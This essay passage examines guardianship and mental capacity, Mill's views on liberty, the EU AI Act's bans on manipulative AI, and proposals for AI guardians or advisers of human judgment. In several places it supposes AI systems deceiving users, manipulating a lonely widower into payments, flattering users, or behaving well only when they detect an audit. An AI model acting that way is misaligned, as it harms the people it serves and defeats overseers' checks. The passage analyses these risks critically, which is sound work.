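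A finding of incapacity can restrict even sex and physical contact between spouses. Bromwich and Millum describe Donna Rayhons, a woman in Iowa with severe Alzheimer's disease, who "lit up" when her husband Henry visited her nursing home. The home's doctor agreed that she could no longer consent to sex, and the staff recommended limiting the couple's physical contact mostly to church on Sundays. Prosecutors later charged Henry with a felony for allegedly having sex with her. He was acquitted because they could not prove that it had happened.

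Guardianship can take away many kinds of decisions at once. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, a form of guardianship. Other people controlled her money and much of her daily life for thirteen years, during which she released albums and headlined a long-running show in Las Vegas. Her case was unusual in most ways, but like other wards, she had to convince a court before she could get out.

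In an 1858 newspaper article that Szerletics quotes, Mill complained that when people in madhouses protested against injustice, others took their protests for "insane delusion". He failed to notice that he did the same to the rebels in India when he put their objections down to a misunderstanding.

Some guardians also steal from the people in their care. In a 2010 report on American guardianship, the US Government Accountability Office identified hundreds of allegations of abuse over twenty years. In 20 cases it examined closely, guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also applied to become certified guardians using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four states they tried. The office picked the 20 cases because something had gone wrong in them, so they don't show how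 common theft is, but they do show that some courts checked guardians poorly.

The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities favours support over guardianship. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life", and obliges governments to provide the support they need to use it. Safeguards must keep that support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. Measures must last for the shortest time possible, and an independent body must review them regularly. The East India Company's rule in India would have failed nearly all of these requirements.

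In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and told governments to replace systems in which one person decides for another with supported decision-making, in which people get help to understand and choose but make the final decision themselves. Suppose a man with Down's syndrome wants to rent a flat. He might ask his sister to explain the lease in simple words and a friend to help tell the landlord what he wants, but he would sign the lease himself. The committee also rejected tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act, because it thinks they deny disabled people a right that others have without passing any test.

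Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely replaced guardianship with support for adults in making their own decisions. Texas became the first American state to recognize supported decision-making agreements in 2015. An earlier case in Virginia had drawn attention to this approach. Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down's syndrome, wanted to live with friends who employed her in their thrift shop, but her mother and stepfather wanted a guardianship that would let them decide where she lived. In 2013 a judge made the friends her guardians for only one year and told them to help her make her own decisions.

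It is harder to say how well support works in general. Michael Wehmeyer and Michelle Schwartz (1997) followed 80 American students with intellectual or learning disabilities for a year after they left school. Of those who had scored high on self-determination, roughly the ability to set and pursue their own goals, 80% had paid work, compared with 43% of those who had scored low. That fits the claim that practice in deciding helps people, but abler students may have found it easier both to pursue their own goals and to get jobs. Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed the research in *Supported Decision-Making* (2013) and found very little evidence on whether support leads to better decisions, or even on whether the decisions are the person's own. They warned that a supporter can steer someone in private with less oversight than a guardian has.

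Critics of the committee also object that some people, such as a woman in a coma, can't decide even with support. The committee answers that others should then act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. This works if the person has left some evidence of what they wanted, but with someone who has had a profound disability since birth, there may be little to interpret, and the interpreter is really deciding for them. A person's wishes can also conflict. A man in a manic episode may insist on giving away his savings, although a month ago he begged his friends to stop him if he ever tried. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather (2018) argue that abolishing capacity tests would leave people like him exposed to their own choices and to others who might exploit them. They would keep the tests and provide support first.

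They seem to be right about these cases, but these are people who couldn't decide even in a quiet room with a patient friend. The widower could, so the objection is no reason to appoint him a guardian. If anything, he needs a supporter who doesn't work for the company.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates the persuader directly. The general ban on manipulation is in Article 5(1)(a), which officials explain in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It applies only if all of the following are true:

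1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

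The maker does not have to intend any of this. The European Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive people because deception makes it better at its task, which matters for any company that trains a model to persuade. But a chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong does not normally break the rule, provided its maker has warned users and installed safeguards. Open persuasion does not normally break it either. A system may appeal to reason and even to emotion if it explains its aims, gives accurate information and lets people make up their own minds.

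The requirement of significant harm leaves a gap. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but thinks the effect on each person must still be significant. A system that tricked ten million people out of three euros each might fall outside the bans, though ordinary consumer law could still apply. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

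Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again if this materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and a system that targets older people with needless insurance. This ban doesn't require proof that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups already have less of that ability, which comes uncomfortably close to presuming incapacity from group membership. But the presumption restricts only the seller, and an eighty-year-old keeps the right to buy insurance.

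The widower's loneliness would give him little help under this second ban. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, so it doesn't mark out a social or economic group. Loneliness may still count under the general ban, where one of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. His lawyers would have to show that the companion had manipulated or deceived him, not just that he had come to love talking to it.

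Nobody yet knows how well the bans work. They have applied since February 2025, but the enforcement rules started to apply only on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found too little practical experience to judge them, and member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), on Portugal's government website, attributed this lack of experience to the absence of reported breaches, but one would expect no reports while nobody was enforcing the bans. The Commission planned to keep monitoring AI companions, mental-health chatbots and addictive design.

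The one clear gap the review found is that neither ban covers tools that make fake sexual images of real people, because these tools don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore separately prohibited systems that generate such images without consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. The prohibition starts on 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

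### If every customer is vulnerable

The test in European consumer law has long been how a sales practice would affect an average consumer, someone "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This standard closely resembles Mill's ordinary amount of understanding. The European Commission applies a similar test to the general ban on manipulation, but lets authorities consider a specific individual when a system tailors its methods so closely that no average victim exists.

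Some scholars think that such systems make the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers obsolete. Ryan Calo argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that companies could use data to find out when and how each customer is easiest to influence. Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax and colleagues developed the idea in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). An old-fashioned salesman had to look for gullible customers, but a system that watches everybody can wait until a careful customer is tired, newly divorced or short of money, and test which approach works on her. It also decides what she sees and in what order, and she can't see what it knows about her. On this view, vulnerability comes from the relationship between a person and a system, and everyone who shops online is in that relationship.

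The argument is persuasive about the cause of the weakness, but it is less clear what a label that covers everybody could do. Research ethics faced this problem earlier. Carol Levine, Ruth Faden and colleagues (2004) complained that guidelines called so many groups vulnerable that almost any possible research subject belonged to one. The word no longer helped an ethics committee decide whom to worry about. Similarly, knowing that all 450 million Europeans are vulnerable does not help an inspector with money for fifty investigations choose which to open. And a warning that works for most people may be useless to a man with an intellectual disability who cannot read it.

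The philosopher Florencia Luna offers a way to keep both points by treating vulnerability as layers that a person may gain or lose, instead of a label for a group. A customer facing a system that studies her has one layer. If she has just lost her husband, she has another for a while, and if she also has dementia, she has a third. The layer everyone shares is a reason for rules about what sellers may do to anybody, and inspectors and charities can use the additional layers to decide where to look first. The two bans in Article 5 work roughly like this, though the second would fit better if it included bereavement and loneliness.

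Being vulnerable in this sense is also different from being unable to decide. Almost every front door is vulnerable to a skilled burglar, but we respond by punishing burglary and selling better locks, not by taking away householders' keys. To move from "every customer is vulnerable" to "no customer can be trusted to choose", officials would need separate evidence about people's abilities.

### Mill and the gambling-house keeper

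In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill considered people who make a living by encouraging others' weaknesses. He held that if people are allowed to do something, others should be allowed to advise them to do it, but he was unsure whether this applied when the adviser makes a living from the advice. He thought people must be free to gamble, but asked whether anyone should be free to keep a gambling house. He placed the question on "the exact boundary line between two principles" and gave arguments on both sides.

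One argument for leaving the gambling-house keeper alone, Mill wrote, is that making money from an act cannot turn it into a crime if it would otherwise be allowed. Another is that if society may do no more than dissuade people from gambling, then "one person should be as free to persuade as another to dissuade". The opposing argument is that the state may not punish gambling as bad, but may treat its badness as an open question and try to keep out advisers who cannot be impartial because they profit from one answer. People would still choose, "either wisely or foolishly, on their own prompting". Mill found considerable force in the opposing argument, but he would not say whether it justified the "moral anomaly" of punishing the keeper while the gambler went free.

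That anomaly largely disappears when the persuader manipulates. A gambling-house keeper helps a man do what he has chosen to do, so the keeper looks like an accomplice to something that isn't a crime. If a companion deceives the widower into paying £40,000, the payment is not really his choice, and only the company has done wrong. A court could cancel his payment, or a regulator could fine the company, without finding him immature. Even if doctors found him unable to make that one decision, he would keep control of his other decisions.

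Mill's doubt still applies to a system that persuades people honestly and for profit. He was firmer about ordinary trade, such as the sale of alcohol. Sellers of drink gain from drunkenness, but people also need them for legitimate purposes, so the state may not ban the trade. Their interest in excess is still "a real evil", he wrote, and it justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise violate liberty. A general-purpose chatbot has far more legitimate uses than a wine merchant. Under this argument, a government could make its owner disclose who pays for a recommendation or give customers two weeks to cancel a large purchase, but it could not ban the chatbot because some people listen to it too much.

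Mill thought society should aim at most to make gambling houses discreet, so that only people who went looking would find them. An equivalent rule for AI systems would let them try to sell something only to people who had asked them to. That would stop an insurer's chatbot from calling people at dinner time. It would do less for the widower, who opens the AI companion himself every night. Discretion is part of his problem, because nobody else hears what the companion tells him. He might be better protected if the company had to keep a record of any conversation that led to a large payment, and his bank could ask him, before sending the money, whether he would like someone independent to read it.

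## Proposals for AI guardians of human judgment

The independent reader that the widower's bank offers him could be another AI system. It could read a year of his conversations with the companion in seconds and point out where the companion had misled him. Several writers have proposed AI systems that would protect or improve people's judgement, and the proposals differ in how much they leave people to decide for themselves.

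These proposals can be compared by who makes the final decision. If the system tells the widower that the £40,000 membership is a bad deal and he buys it anyway, the system is his adviser. If it can stop the payment over his objections, it is his guardian, at least for payments. Taking advice from a system, however clever, is a form of supported decision-making, because the widower still decides.

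### Asking, steering and filtering

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) makes the proposal that leaves the most to the user's own judgment. He expects life to become so complicated that people who refuse AI help will struggle to get anything done. People who accept it may end up with priorities that come from the system instead of from themselves, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

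Koralus's solution is an AI system that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student knows the main views on a subject and the questions their defenders have to answer, but doesn't try to convert her to his own view. She should end up with an opinion she could keep no matter which of the relevant questions she was asked. Koralus calls this state "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means relating to questions). He thinks an opinion reached this way is the student's own even if someone else supplied the questions.

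He gives the example of a man in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would order the same if he thought about it for an hour. The delivery app shows him a large banner about the most popular dish in the area. He worries about missing out and orders that instead. The app hasn't removed any option or told him anything false, but he would drop that choice if asked a few sensible questions about what he wants from dinner.

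Koralus's proposal offers a way to tell whether someone reached an opinion herself or was given it by a persuader. Anyone who uses Mill against machine persuasion needs such a test. It is hard to apply, because nobody can ask a person every relevant question and see whether she changes her mind, and people disagree about which questions are relevant. Whoever picks the questions also has considerable power. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own view guides which questions come up, and that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher". He answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth, but users then need a way to check that it is.

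The American law professor Cass Sunstein would let AI steer people's choices as well as inform them. In *Brave New World?* (2024), he describes "choice engines", which use information about a person to recommend what to choose. A shopper might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, and get a short list. A more paternalistic engine might enrol each employee in the pension plan that seems to suit him and let him switch. Another might make him click through several warnings before he can pick a plan with high fees. The most paternalistic would be his guardian, forbidding every plan except the one it rated best for him.

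Sunstein argues for choice engines by pointing to the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A choice engine could leave people alone if they don't need help. It could also correct for present bias, which is giving too little weight to the future, when a buyer refuses to pay $800 more for a car that would save him $8,000 over ten years. Sunstein warns that choice engines may be biased themselves or serve the companies that run them, and he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

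Koralus objects that personalized steering is hard to hold to account. People who all see the same warning label can complain about it together, but they have no common experience to discuss if an AI system steers each of them differently. He also asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they wanted a soda, and concludes that such systems make sense only if somebody other than the user controls them. This goes a little too far, since people do pay for apps that lock them out of their own phones. But those people chose to be locked out, and Sunstein also has in mind choice engines that the law requires.

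A filter would decide what reaches people. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, suggests building AI systems that can tell manipulative material from useful information, so that people can screen what they read. A user can look at a pension plan recommended by a choice engine and reject it, but he can't overrule a filter's decision about a message he never saw, even if he can turn the filter off.

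The essay also warns that trying to ensure truthfulness could lock in present mistakes. A filter trained on what most geologists believed in 1920 would probably have blocked the argument that continents move.

### Homeschoolers in the year 3000

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has suggested going further, with what he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which AI would support or correct people's philosophical reasoning itself. He raised the idea in response to a blog post about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000.

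The post assumes that AI systems do roughly what people want, no one person seizes power, and everyone has enough to live on. In this scenario, the outside world still becomes frightening. Swindlers now study very rich people closely because it is profitable, and cheap AI would make it profitable to study everyone that closely. Parents who wanted to shield their children would often be right about the danger.

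AI would also make it much easier to shield children. Parents could order ten thousand novels that shared their values and were as exciting as ordinary bestsellers. A tutor could teach calculus superbly and never mention evolution, while another system read every message the children received. Today, children from closed communities often struggle to find work later because they lack qualifications and contacts, but nobody in this world needs to work. And if medicine had ended death from old age, the church elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

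Many of the author's friends reply that people would want their beliefs to follow the evidence if they thought about it carefully. The author doubts this, because many people care more about a particular belief than about believing what a wiser version of themselves would. If an AI system told a devout family that its faith was unfounded, the family would keep the faith and switch to a system that supported it.

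If governments left the shields alone, a girl could spend her whole life inside an arrangement her parents chose before she was born. Turning eighteen would change little if her parents' system had written or approved everything she had ever read. But a government that forced the shields to let in other views would have to decide which views every child, and perhaps every adult, must hear, and then make AI companies deliver them. It could use the same power against any group it disliked.

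Mill's plan for schooling eases the dilemma for children. In chapter V of *On Liberty* he proposed public examinations confined to facts. On disputed subjects such as religion, examiners could ask only which opinions people held and on what grounds. The girl would have to learn why biologists believe in evolution, but she wouldn't have to agree with them. A skilled AI tutor could still teach her to recite the answer while despising it. Mill's plan also doesn't help adults who keep the shield on or choose one for the first time.

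### Could everyone agree on what good reasoning is?

Dai's proposal is meant to avoid both sides of the dilemma. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. If researchers found a true theory of metaphilosophy, AI systems could use it to help people resist harmful ideas and catch their own mistakes. Suppose a clever argument convinces a woman that she must give her savings to a new religious movement. Such a system might show her that the argument uses the word "duty" in two different senses. Dai's description leaves open whether she could ignore the correction. If she could, the AI would be her adviser, despite the word "paternalism".

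In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai worries that hostile AI systems could corrupt human values, and that even systems built to serve people could do so without anyone intending it. He points out that machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, and he sees no reason to think that human values are free of such weaknesses. He wants to pause AI development, probably for several decades, until researchers have solved metaphilosophy. He hopes that most people would then accept the solution, much as they accept standards of reasoning in mathematics and science today, and that nobody would have to impose it.

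Other participants raised two objections. The first was that many people would judge a theory of reasoning by whether it threatened their existing beliefs, and that only methods of persuasion that would work equally well for any other theory could change their minds. The second was that there may be no good theory to find, especially if Dai wanted it to be more certain than mathematics.

Dai answered the second objection by saying he had meant only more certain than our current understanding of mathematical reasoning, which still has large gaps. For instance, philosophers haven't settled whether numbers exist independently of us. He thought it would be very strange if no amount of time or computing power could show how good a philosophical argument was. If that were true, he hoped research would at least explain why.

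He found the first objection "quite plausible" but suggested several ways round it. People might like the theory enough to accept it even though it contradicted them. Or the contradiction might appear only after far more computation than anyone could yet do, so people wouldn't reject the theory for it. Finally, the theory could help decide what to do about those who rejected it, and might justify central policies, or methods of persuasion that work equally well for any belief.

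This last answer will not reassure the people it is about. They reject the theory, and its supporters would use that same theory to decide whether they may be overridden. British officials in India were in a similar position when they judged whether Indians were ready to judge for themselves. Dai's second suggestion is easier to defend. People often accept a fair procedure before they know how it will affect them, as when two sides agree to arbitration. But if the theory's designers knew that it would overturn a group's religion and kept quiet, the group's agreement would not be "undeceived".

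A milder version might not need everyone to agree. In an interview with Dai, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* raises the question of whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or only to design good institutions. Catholics and atheists already accept the same courts without sharing a theory of reasoning. However, such institutions protect people from each other and don't correct anyone's philosophy. To correct someone's philosophy against their will, officials would have to meet something like Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof by showing that the interference was very likely to improve beliefs. They could hardly show this without an agreed way to tell which beliefs are better.

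### A guardian who can win every argument

A guardian that only blocks a superhuman persuader's messages doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it will miss some of them. If the persuader has already convinced a widower that his daughter wants his money, the guardian will have to talk him out of it while the persuader keeps arguing for it. A guardian that usually succeeded would probably be a superhuman persuader itself.

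The widower's opinion of his guardian would then tell us very little. Suppose that half of all guardians are good, and that 95% of the wards of good guardians approve of them. The bad ones are nearly as persuasive, so 90% of their wards approve too. When we learn that a ward approves, the probability that his guardian is good should become:

P(good, given approval) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

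His approval has raised the probability that his guardian is good by about one percentage point. A complaint would change it more. Only 5% of wards with good guardians complain, against 10% of those with bad ones, so a complaint should lower the probability from 50% to about 33%. Anyone supervising guardians should therefore give far more weight to complaints than to satisfaction surveys. The East India Company did the opposite when it treated the Indian revolt as a misunderstanding. A supervisor would also have to allow for complaints that a rival persuader had planted.

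People might try to judge a guardian by its record instead. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how this could go wrong. An AI assistant correctly answers a man's everyday questions, where he can check the answers. He naturally starts to trust it on matters he can't check, lets it summarize the news for him, and becomes dependent on that one product. Accuracy on everyday questions is some evidence of accuracy in general, but it is poor evidence of what the system will do when its owner wants something from him.

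The problem is worst where people have no answers to check against. A Forethought podcast discusses whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to assess work beyond our own level. It also discusses the risk that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. People who choose the guardian whose philosophy sounds most sensible may just be choosing the one that agrees with them.

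### Do people notice bad advice?

A ward can hold a guardian to account only if he notices bad guidance and then trusts the guardian less. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested something close to this in three experiments with people in Britain.

In the first, 189 people read six everyday moral problems. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Each participant read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, in favour of either the selfish or the generous choice. Landes and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the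 philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but advice attributed to him did not influence their answers any more.

The second experiment, with 490 participants, tested whether giving people a reason to distrust an adviser would weaken its influence. Participants first answered one of two dilemmas and then tried out a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give useless advice to half of them. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at −33 and the useful version at 38. Both groups then read the same sensible-sounding advice about their original dilemma and answered it again. The advice moved their answers, and the researchers could not detect any difference in its effect between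 the two groups.

This could mean people were sensibly judging the advice on its merits, since an unreliable adviser can still make a good point. The third experiment tested that explanation. All 663 participants used a helpful AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish choice. One group read good reasons for the recommendation. Another read a neutral description of the problem instead of reasons. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

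The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons had no detectable extra effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and treat it cautiously. They propose that people follow advice that "seems good enough" and stop only when something is obviously wrong with it.

Both findings count against the hope that wards will supervise their guardians. The participants could recognize a poor record, but recognizing it didn't protect them from the next plausible suggestion. A guardian with bad aims would presumably avoid obviously absurd remarks, such as talk of sentient laptops. A heuristic like this one would not catch advice that got slightly worse every month but always sounded reasonable.

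The experiments, however, were limited to imaginary choices with small stakes. Most people can think of the reasons for taking an extra $100 by themselves, which may be why reading them made no difference. But information seemed to matter a great deal on the political questions that Hackenburg and colleagues used. People might also watch an adviser more closely if they had lost money by following its advice.

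### Safeguards and how they could fail

People could authorize a guardian before any persuader has influenced them. A man with bipolar disorder might do this before a manic episode, and the widower could ask his bank to block large payments to AI companies. If the widower later says he has changed his mind, he may be under a persuader's influence, or he may have learned something. A guardian that can't tell which will sometimes enforce an opinion he has outgrown. Many people have already been talking to chatbots for years, so a persuader might have influenced their authorization too. The homeschooled girl never authorized a guardian herself, because her parents did it for her.

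A guardian with a narrow job is safer. If it can only delay payments above £5,000, people can list its decisions, check them and see what harm its mistakes do. But persuaders could evade it. The companion could first turn the widower against his daughter, who would have warned him, and then ask for forty payments of £1,000. Each such success would be a reason to widen the guardian's powers, first to smaller payments and then to his messages, until its job was no longer narrow.

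Competition between guardians would give people a warning whenever two guardians disagreed. Koralus wants a market in which AI systems compete and users own the ones they rely on, so that neither a company nor a government can take them over. The weakness of this idea is that people could shop around for an AI system that agreed with them, as the family in the year 3000 would. *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly argues that systems trained on customers' reactions will tend to tell people what they want to hear. Rival systems may also make the same errors if their makers trained them on the same data. When they disagree, the widower has to decide which of two brilliant persuaders to believe, although one of them could at least point him to evidence he can check himself.

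Outside auditors could avoid some of this by testing a guardian without asking for its opinion. They might send it a thousand messages, half known frauds, and count how many frauds it stopped and how many honest messages it blocked. They could do this for investment offers but not for metaphilosophy, where nobody knows the right answers. A guardian that could distinguish a test from ordinary use might also behave well only during tests. To catch this, auditors would need to read real conversations, but Koralus argues that systems involved in people's private thinking need even stronger privacy than free speech does. The ward could choose which conversations to release, but a skilled guardian would influence that choice too.

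A right to leave seems to be the simplest protection, and Mill would have insisted on it, but the experiments on moral advice suggest that many people wouldn't notice when they ought to leave. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuasive guardian wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently if it could persuade people to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wore off. The AI's effect faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but that would do little to protect someone who talked to their guardian every day.

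The right to leave also conflicts with advance authorization. If the widower can dismiss his guardian at any moment, the companion only has to persuade him to do it. If he can't, he can be stuck with a bad guardian. A two-week notice period would be a reasonable compromise if the persuader were a salesman in a hurry, but a patient companion could wait. Guardianship could instead lapse every year unless the ward renewed it after a month without the guardian. During that month he could consult friends and find out how he manages alone. Other persuaders could also reach him, so his bank might keep a limit on his payments until the month was over.

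Education or enhancement would be the most attractive remedy, because guardianship could then end, as it does when children grow up. Schools could teach people how AI persuaders work and let them practise against one. A drug or implant might one day help people follow long arguments. But persuaders could adapt to better-educated people, and those with the enhancement might claim the right to look after everyone else. The choice of teacher also matters, because a guardian could teach its wards to recognize every form of manipulation except its own, which would leave them very confident in their own judgment and very loyal to the guardian.

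Most of these safeguards are easier to apply to an adviser than to a guardian. An adviser's mistake does harm only if the user follows the advice, and he can compare it with a friend's before he acts. A guardian's mistake takes effect even when the ward recognizes it. But if the user nearly always follows his adviser, this difference is small in practice.

### Faculties that grow only by use

Mill would have had an objection even if all the safeguards worked and the guardian were wise and honest. In chapter III of *On Liberty*, he argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that mental powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". He admits that someone who never chose for himself might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what "his comparative worth as a human being" would be.

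Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord, uses this argument against Sunstein. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein emphasizes that Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek gave freedom of choice "epistemic foundations", meaning a basis in what people know. He argues that choice engines can make up for missing information and biases while preserving that freedom. McCord replies that Mill cared at least as much about what choosing does to the chooser. A woman who accepts a choice engine's recommendation may get a better car than she would have picked. If she does the same with every important decision for ten years, she will still be able to refuse a recommendation, but she will have lost the judgement that makes refusing worthwhile.

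McCord thinks reliance on the choice engine reinforces itself. The better the engine does, the more sensible it is for the user to rely on it, and the more she relies on it, the less able she is to do without it. Her tastes also adjust to its recommendations, until she can't tell whether it is serving tastes she already had or ones it has shaped. He quotes Tocqueville's description of a mild and far-seeing power that would resemble a parent's if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but that instead tries to keep them in childhood.

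He cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with high-school students. Those who could use ChatGPT did 48% better than other students on practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam they took without it. They did not notice that they were learning less, much as McCord predicts for users of choice engines.

The same experiment also supports the opposite reply, that a well-designed system could exercise people's faculties. Bastani and colleagues gave another group a version that offered hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. Those students did even better in the practice sessions, and the loss in the exam largely disappeared. Koralus's philosophy tutor would apply this approach to adult decisions. It would ask the car buyer how far she drives and whether she would rather have lower bills or more room, and then leave her to decide. Her choices would be more considered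 than they are now, when she has only an hour and a salesman beside her.

But the reply works much better for advisers than for guardians. A guardian could ask its ward excellent questions and let her practise on small matters, as parents do. If it overruled every choice it thought seriously mistaken, however, she would never have to live with such a choice, and she would know this while choosing. Driving instructors have the same difficulty, so they eventually let learners drive alone. A tutor can also lose customers to a system that just gives the answer, since most people who ask which washing machine to buy don't want to be taught how to choose one. Mill didn't expect anyone to deliberate about everything, and people could reasonably hand such choices over to save their effort for decisions they care about, such as how to vote.

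The makers of an AI guardian could test whether it was weakening people by copying the exam in that experiment. They would give the guardian to some volunteers, chosen at random. After a year, they would take it away and have all the volunteers face the same sales pitches and political arguments alone. If those who had used the guardian did worse than those who hadn't, it would have made them more dependent, even if they were grateful for it.
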